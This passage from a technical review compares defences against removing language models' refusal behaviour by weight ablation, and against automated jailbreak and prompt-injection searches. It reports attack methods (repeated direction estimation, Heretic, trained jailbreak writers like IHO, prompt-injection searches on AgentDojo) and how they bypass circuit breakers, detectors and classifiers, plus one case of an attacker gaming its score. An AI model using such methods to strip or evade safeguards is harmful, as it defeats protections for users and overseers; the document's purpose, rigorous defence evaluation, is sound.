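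Squaring alone is not enough. With random decoy directions, ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.8% after Muhamed and colleagues optimised the directions. The optimisation uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and leaves the other weights unchanged. It rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones as before, behaving the same after a simulated ablation, and making refusal words more likely than compliant ones as the first token. One run takes about 2 minutes on one graphics processor, against 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. Muhamed and colleagues therefore say DDO takes 30 to 450 times less time, but this compares single runs. They tried 30 settings for each model, which would take about an hour at 2 minutes each.

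### Spreading the decoy over several directions

An attacker can remove several directions instead of one. For an attacker who removes the k strongest, Muhamed and colleagues prove that

overlap with refusal ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

whenever σ_k is larger than ρ. Here σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy component, ρ is the size of everything else in the attacker's measurements, and ρ_R is the part of that remainder that belongs to refusal. In the example, σ₁ is 12 and both ρ and ρ_R are 4, so the overlap can be at most 0.5 (it is actually 0.32).

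To keep σ_k high, the defender has to spread the decoy's energy over k directions. Spreading it equally gives the highest possible σ_k, which is B/√k, where B is the square root of the total energy. Splitting the decoy of strength 12 equally over four directions gives each a strength of 6. The bound then becomes 4/(6 − 4) = 2, which guarantees nothing because an overlap cannot exceed 1. Preparing for attackers who remove more directions therefore weakens the protection against those who remove only one.

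Tests on Llama 3 8B only partly fit the theory. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of decoy units per layer from one to four, each reading a slightly different direction, the success rate of attacks that removed one direction rose from 10% to 27%, as predicted. The success rate of attacks that removed 16 directions fell from 5% to 2%, a small difference. But against a single decoy, removing two directions succeeded less often (1%) than removing one (10%), which the theory does not predict. In another of their tests, removing 16 directions succeeded 39% of the time against a single decoy, rather than 5%, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. Even with four units, the energy was unevenly spread, with the strongest component 15 times the size of the second.

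The proof also covers only the angle between the attacker's directions and the refusal direction. As the example showed, a small overlap with a very strong decoy can still remove a lot of the refusal signal. Muhamed and colleagues assume that a model with low overlap will keep refusing, so support for DDO depends on its test results.

### Three tiers of attack

Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO against three kinds of attacker. The first estimates a direction once at each layer and ablates it. The second uses Heretic, which searches automatically for the most effective weight edit. The third re-estimates the direction after each ablation and ablates again, for up to eight rounds. All three may know that DDO is in use, but none retrains the model or has the original weights.

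The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B. The adaptive column gives the highest ASR in any round according to one judge, while the other two ASR columns give averages across three judges. The safe prompts come from XSTest.

| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic | Adaptive, worst round | Safe prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% | 94.8% | 68.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% | 67.6% |
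| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 64.4% |
| DDO, one decoy per layer | 1.8% | 18.0% | – | 91.6% | 66.8% |
| DDO, eight groups of decoys | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% | 94.0% | 64.7% |

DDO works as intended against a single round of ablation. The version with eight groups kept refusing and still scored 7.96 out of ten on MT-Bench, the conversation test, so the attacker seems to have removed something the model did not need. Attack success rates were low against the trained defences partly because ablation broke the models. ReFAT's MT-Bench score fell to 2.46, RepBend's to 4.00 and that of circuit breakers to 5.40. This damage also helps explain the conflicting results on ReFAT. Standard ablation rarely obtained harmful answers from the ReFAT model, but Heretic succeeded almost as often as it did against an undefended model.

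Repeated estimation defeated every defence in the comparison. The highest attack success rate against DDO was only 8 percentage points below the highest against the undefended model. The attack did reduce the quality of DDO's output more. DDO's MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17 by the round with the highest success rate, while the undefended model lost only 0.4 points in its equivalent round. However, all eight rounds take only about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

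With DDO, standard ablation succeeded less than 10% of the time on models from all six families that Muhamed and colleagues tested, compared with 66.5% to 90.7% without a defence. The single-decoy version lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. DDO also kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% on seven more models with up to 24 billion parameters. But the comparisons using Heretic and the adaptive attack cover only Llama 3 8B.

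Muhamed and colleagues also tried to find the rewired units and switch them off, but this recovered only part of the lost compliance. They argue that the units are hard to pick out, which seems optimistic because the rewired unit ranked first in the attacker's search in three of the four layers they list.

A more basic limit is that DDO assumes attackers lack the original weights. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms and other distributors could apply DDO to the models they pass on, but an attacker can use the original instead if it is still available elsewhere. DDO is therefore most useful to a developer who applies it before the first release.

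### Removing the gap between harmful and harmless prompts

INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues, removes the signal that the attacker measures. ReFAT and DeepRefusal leave harmful and harmless activations far apart. INSEP brings the two groups together along the difference in means. At each layer it measures their separability,

d = (gap between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

where the means and variances are those of the activations' components along the estimated refusal direction. With a gap of 4 and two variances of 1, d is 8. If training cuts the gap to 1, d falls to 0.5. Shrinking every activation by half would halve the gap but quarter the variances, so the model can't lower d in that way.

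Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. An exact search picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce d on them, concentrating on the layer where d is largest. Each step re-estimates the direction, as an attacker would. Three further losses preserve the model's own refusals, preserve its helpful answers, and train it to refuse even after a compliant opening.

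On Llama 3.2 1B, the estimated direction originally ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP, this fell to 48.8%, no better than chance. Another direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it did not stop the model from refusing. Even on the undefended model, removing this direction was a less effective attack, with an average harm score of 0.40 compared with 0.54 for removing the difference in means. Brugere and colleagues conclude that this direction tracks what a prompt is about, not whether the model will refuse. They infer that refusal after INSEP depends on something that ablating one direction can't remove, but they don't locate it.

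Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on the same eight models as ReFAT, again using average harm scores from 0 to 1 instead of ASRs. The SOM attack removes several directions at once. The combined score, where higher is better, multiplies safety by the lowest of three measures of answer quality and by the share of MMLU accuracy retained. This prevents a broken model from ranking highly.

| Defence | Ablation | SOM | Heretic | Prefilling | Combined score |
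|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.469 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.799 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.563 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.517 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.556 |

INSEP was weaker on Mistral 7B than on average, with harm scores ranging from 0.23 to 0.37 depending on the attack. Over-refusal increased on all eight models, usually by a few percentage points, but on Phi-4 it rose from 10.3% to 21.7%. Phi-4 also had the largest loss on MMLU, at 3.8 points.

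The rival defences had been run at their published settings, and tuning improved some of them. When Brugere and colleagues searched 100 configurations of each of five methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, the combined score of circuit breakers rose from 0.459 to 0.763, still below INSEP's 0.864. That score is an average across attacks, but an attacker would choose the one that works. The tuned model failed against plain ablation, which gave a harm score of 0.824.

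The mechanism accounts for only part of INSEP's success. When Brugere and colleagues dropped the separability loss and chose the training prompts at random, the harm score under ablation on the same model was 0.430, compared with 0.052 for the full method and 0.801 for no defence. About half the benefit therefore came from ordinary training on refusals and helpful answers.

### Attackers who look elsewhere or retrain

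INSEP trains on activations at the last token of the prompt, so an informed attacker would try other positions. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who searched the last five positions raised the worst harm score to 0.328, well below the undefended model's 0.795. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered this score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. Estimating the refusal direction from a different collection of prompts did not help the attacker; the harm score was 0.033.

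Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find cones of refusal directions in ordinary models. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to look for a new direction in the defended model. They say that INSEP makes attacks that rely on estimating a direction harder, but that it is "not an impossibility result against every attacker".

Retraining is enough to defeat INSEP. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defence. The other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Brugere and colleagues left retraining out of their main comparison because it did not separate the defences. That is fair for ranking them, but it also means that none gave meaningful protection against retraining. Defences designed to resist retraining are also vulnerable to abliteration. In Young's survey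 of earlier work, abliteration succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with these defences when the attacker could choose the best of 96 edits, compared with 99% without a defence.

### Whether protection carries over to text attacks

DDO gives the most direct evidence. On Llama 3 8B, the single-decoy version cut GCG's ASR from 27.7% to 1.7%, but PAIR's only from 55.1% to 37.5%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the decoy units restore some of the refusal signal that GCG suppresses. A simpler explanation is that DDO's training rewards the model for starting with refusal words instead of compliant ones, and GCG normally searches for prompts that produce compliant openings. If so, a search with a different objective might do much better, but Muhamed and colleagues did not test one.

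The only result for INSEP is from prefilling, and it partly reflects training on compliant openings. Without that part of the training, INSEP's harm score under prefilling on Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.062, compared with 0.022 for the full method and 0.101 with no defence.

Defences against jailbreak prompts don't reliably protect against ablation. With circuit breakers, standard ablation succeeded only 1.1% of the time on Llama 3 8B. But when Muhamed and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers on other models, ablation succeeded 77.6% of the time on Qwen3 8B and 65.0% on Gemma 2 9B, barely less than on the undefended Gemma. They also tried an edit meant to make GCG's search harder, and ablation still succeeded 84% of the time. A developer who wants protection against both jailbreak prompts and ablation has to test for both.

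### Whether newer models are harder to abliterate

Even without a special defence, better safety training might make refusals harder to remove. The developer of a newer removal method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), claimed that removing estimated refusal directions increasingly fails on recent models. ARA optimises the weight edit without first estimating a direction, so defences that spoil the estimate might have little effect on it.

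Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each method had the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could change the model's first-token predictions. An automated judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the search.

From the older to the newer model in each pair, the change in refusal rate ranged from −1 to +37 percentage points after direction-based removal, and from −26 to +34 points after ARA. Only OLMo's increased resistance to direction-based removal was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. ARA lost less of its effectiveness than the direction-based methods on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, but more on the newer model in one of the Qwen pairs.

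The choice of test prompts could reverse which model appeared more resistant. The newer Gemma model seemed to resist direction-based removal of refusal better than the older one, but the whole increase in refusals came from requests for malicious code. On the public sets of harmful prompts, it refused less than the older model.

These results don't measure how hard it would be for a more determined attacker to remove refusals, because every method had a fixed budget and Young ran ARA only once per model. Nobody has checked the judge against human labels on models edited in this way. Even so, the results vary too much between model families to support a general claim that newer models keep their refusals better. Where resistance did increase, the comparison can't identify the cause, since a newer model may differ from its predecessor in architecture as well as in safety training.

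## Tests that set adaptive attackers against many defences

Most of the results so far come from a defence's own developers or from rivals who re-tested a few methods. Two larger studies ran similar attacks on many defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero.

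### One defence in twelve acts on activations

Of the 12, only circuit breakers change how a model represents harmful content. Ten of the others guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a calendar entry. Some of these change the text of the prompt, some retrain the model to ignore hidden instructions, and others run a separate detector or a secret check. The remaining defence, RPO, guards against jailbreaks by adding optimised text to the prompt. The 90% figure is therefore strong evidence that developers test defences against attacks that are too weak, but it is little evidence about ReFAT, HARC, JBShield or INSEP, which Nasr and colleagues did not attack.

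Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search (gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers), but not all four on every defence. They tested circuit breakers only with reinforcement learning. A second language model reads how the defence works, writes a prompt, sees the reply and a score, and revises the prompt, with five attempts per session. It learns which prompts work by training on the results of many sessions, 32 for each request. They report an attack success rate of 100% against circuit breakers on *HarmBench* requests.

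Some of those successes may be of little use to an attacker. The score that guided the search combined the *HarmBench* judge's verdict with how likely the model was to write a chosen harmful text. That judge tends to count answers as successful attacks even if they start out harmful and then turn into nonsense, as Simko and colleagues found with circuit breakers. Still, the result agrees with the earlier re-tests, in which stronger searches and longer conversations also got past this defence.

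For the defences against prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues mostly used a search in which a language model proposes new versions of the attack text, with up to 800 tries. They ran this search on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks such as handling email and calendars. The table gives their results for seven defences added to two commercial models. The static attack is a fixed template, and the last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

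| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
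| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested only the template would have given every configuration a perfect score. But the search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model. PromptGuard left that rate unchanged, while spotlighting lowered it to 47%.

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on fixed examples. Drawing on experience with image classifiers, they argue that training gives meaningful robustness only when developers optimise attacks during training, and only against those kinds of attack. LAT and CAT meet this condition because they search for harmful shifts during training, but Nasr and colleagues tested neither.

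### An attacker that learns to write jailbreaks

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked LAT and CAT as well as circuit breakers. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains one language model to write jailbreaks for another. In each round, the attacker writes prompts for a set of harmful requests, the target answers them, and a judge grades the answers. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the best ones and less likely to write ones like the worst. IHO needs only the target's replies, so it also works on a system that includes a separate detector.

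Each target had its own attacker, trained on 60 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and tested on 40 new ones. The attacker had 512 tries per request, and a request counted as a success if the StrongREJECT judge scored any answer above 0.8 out of 1. StrongREJECT also guided the training, so the results on the new requests were also checked with the *HarmBench* judge. "Untrained" in the table is an earlier attack built on the same model without this training.

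| Target | IHO, training requests | Untrained, new requests | IHO, new requests | Untrained, *HarmBench* judge | IHO, *HarmBench* judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Circuit breakers | 62% | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers and detector | 35% | 20% | 57% | 30% | 35% |
| LAT | 55% | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| CAT | 57% | 23% | 53% | 28% | 53% |

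The detector, a small version of PolyGuard, reads both the prompt and the answer and replaces harmful output with a fixed refusal. IHO still succeeded on 35% of the training requests and 57% of the new ones against circuit breakers and the detector combined. Limbach and colleagues suggest that the new requests were slightly easier, since other attacks also did better on them.

Training raised the attacker's success rate on new requests against circuit breakers with the detector from 20% to 57% under StrongREJECT, but only from 30% to 35% under the *HarmBench* judge, a difference of two requests out of 40. Much of the gain on this target may therefore come from learning what StrongREJECT rewards. The gains against LAT and CAT are more convincing because they appear under both judges.

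Human labels are consistent with this. When the untrained attacker faced circuit breakers, StrongREJECT counted successes on 22 of 60 requests, but one of the researchers, who read every flagged answer without knowing which attack or defence had produced it, confirmed only 7. Limbach and colleagues used similar labels to correct the other results. The correction lowered IHO's success rate more against circuit breakers than against the other targets they checked, but the rate stayed clearly above the untrained attacker's.

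The results also depend on the attacker. Limbach and colleagues also applied their training to PAIR, the attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language. This raised its ASR on every target except circuit breakers, where the ASR fell even though the average harm score rose. They think PAIR may have learned to ask for milder things that the model would partly answer.

### Whether each prompt needs separate work

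In tests by Limbach and colleagues, training an attacker on 60 requests raised its success on another 40 by 20 percentage points against LAT and 25 against CAT, as scored by the *HarmBench* judge. The attacker needed more tries on the new requests, but no further training. LeVi and colleagues expected that removing compliance directions would force attackers to optimise a separate jailbreak for each request. If these defences had that effect, the training should have helped little with the new requests.

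This doesn't directly refute LeVi and colleagues, since none of these defences tries to remove a compliance direction. IHO works only with text, so its results can't show whether its prompts move activations in a common direction. A few ways of rewording a request may be all that carries over. But that would still be a problem for their argument, because an attacker who can reuse a way of writing prompts doesn't need a shared direction. A defence could remove every known compliance direction and still be vulnerable to this kind of reuse.

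With the published settings, training IHO's reusable attacker takes about 92,000 prompts to the target over six rounds, or some 1,500 for each training request. The final test adds 512 tries, so IHO had a much larger budget on the training requests than the other attacks, which got about 512 tries in all. When the attacker is reused, the training prompts are spread over the new requests, which adds about 92 prompts per request for 1,000 requests and about nine for 10,000. Anyone who downloads a trained attacker can skip the training, and Limbach and colleagues intend to release theirs.

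Attackers transferred less reliably to other models. Attackers trained on one well-defended model worked on others, which suggests that the defences share weaknesses. Attackers trained on weakly protected models were ineffective against much more robust ones, and those trained on robust models lost some of their success on weak ones. Limbach and colleagues conclude that when two models differ greatly, an attacker trained on one cannot replace an attacker trained against the other's defence.

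One attack did transfer well to a commercial system, GLM-5.3-Flash, an inexpensive reasoning model whose provider runs an undisclosed content classifier alongside it. With 128 tries per request, an attacker trained on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of 40 requests, and one trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0%, a difference of only three requests. The untrained attacker succeeded on 27.5%. These figures are based on StrongREJECT scores, but Limbach and colleagues report that success remained high after they used human labels to correct for false positives.

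### Knowledge of the defence and choice of objective

A defence should be tested against a strong attacker who knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% with a full description of it. Knowledge mattered even more against JBShield, which Derya and Sunar rarely got past until their search also targeted the detector.

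The attacker should also try several objectives, because a defence can block attacks that pursue one objective and still fail against those that pursue another. Limbach and colleagues ran eight attacks on the circuit-breaker model and scored them with the same judge. On the training requests, GCG never succeeded, Best-of-N succeeded on 5%, an earlier trained attacker called Jailbreak-R1 on 13%, and IHO on 62%, so a developer who ran only GCG could have reported perfect robustness. For a defence that protects a direction, a good test would include at least a search for a compliant opening, one that rewards harmful content in the whole answer, and one that targets the activations the defence relies on.

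IHO learns from the defended model's replies, but nobody redesigns it for each defence, so Limbach and colleagues call it "adapting" rather than "adaptive". A specialist who studied one defence might find a much easier way to break it.

Even a thorough attack can miss a weakness. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They advise developers, who know best where their own defence might be weak, to try to break it by hand before publishing it and to release it in a form that other people can easily attack.

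### Budgets and repeated tries

An ASR means little without the number of tries behind it. If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try succeeds 40% of the time within 10 tries and 92% of the time within 50, since 0.95^50 is about 0.08. Halving the chance to 2.5% lowers the 50-try figure to 72%, but about 101 tries bring it back to 92%. With the 512 tries that IHO gets, a 0.5% chance per try is enough to reach 92%. Two papers could therefore correctly report ASRs of 5% and 92% for the same defence, depending on how many tries they allow.

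Real tries are rarely independent. If the 5% is an average over requests, and one request in 20 always works while the others never do, the ASR stays at 5% however many tries the attacker makes. Most defences probably fall between this extreme and full independence. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries, so the later tries added much less than the formula predicts. They expect several separate searches to do better than one long one.

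A study can avoid assuming a fixed chance by recording many answers to each request. If k of m recorded answers were harmful, the chance that a random selection of n of them includes at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 harmful answers among 100, a selection of 50 includes at least one 97% of the time. Putting the observed 5% into the simpler formula gives 92%. Limbach and colleagues prefer the exact count because the simpler formula, applied to an observed rate, gives too low an estimate on average. They compute it separately for each request, so easy requests don't hide hard ones.

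Providers of hosted services can cut attackers off. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), and they chose GLM as their commercial target instead. Nobody can limit the number of attempts against a model with open weights, so a defence for one must hold attacks to a far lower success rate per attempt to give the same protection.

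### False successes and lost usefulness

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the model never answers harmfully, but the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers. By the same formula, the apparent ASR over 512 tries is 40%, and it rises to 99% if the judge wrongly flags one in 100.

The harm threshold can affect results as much as the choice of judge. When Limbach and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.8 to 0.5, IHO's success rate on the training requests rose to at least 98% for every target, and to 100% for circuit breakers with the detector. The lower threshold counts as a success one printed answer, scored 0.55, that few people would call a serious failure. In it, the circuit-breaker model responds to a request about cannibalism with ordinary advice on cooking and food hygiene.

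An attacker trained on a score may also learn to exploit it. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score gave no information about the defence. A second judge not used in the search helps catch such cases, as it did for IHO, and people should also read a sample of the answers scored as successful.

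Finally, a test has to measure how the defence affects ordinary users. PIGuard reduced the search's success on Gemini to 71%, the lowest in that column of the first table, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues say that all the detectors substantially reduced usefulness. In their figures, however, PromptGuard left Gemini's completion rate almost unchanged, though it also gave little protection. For jailbreak defences, the equivalent measure is over-refusal. Mia and colleagues would also measure response time, because a model that carries out a long task may have to run the defence again at every step.

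### How much effort people need

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which people attacked ten models on 40 prompt-injection challenges. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. Some challenges relied on the model's own safety training, while others added one of five defences: spotlighting, a repeated user prompt, the Protect AI detector, PromptGuard or MELON. The participants did not know which challenges had a defence, but they beat every one.

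At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario while the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

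The contest also shows why a large drop in success per try may not be enough. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need about 6 for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. That is a big increase for one person typing prompts, but a crowd can make 173 attempts quickly, and one success gives everyone else a working example.

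These figures concern hidden instructions in office tasks, which may be easier or harder to get past a model than a request for dangerous information. For jailbreaks, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on GPT-5 took significant human effort, and that no earlier public work had described a successful automated attack on Anthropic models protected by separate safety classifiers. "Significant effort" can't be converted into hours or money. Both findings also concern complete systems, in which safety training and, in Anthropic's case, classifiers work together, so they don't show how much protection a defence that acts on activations would add.
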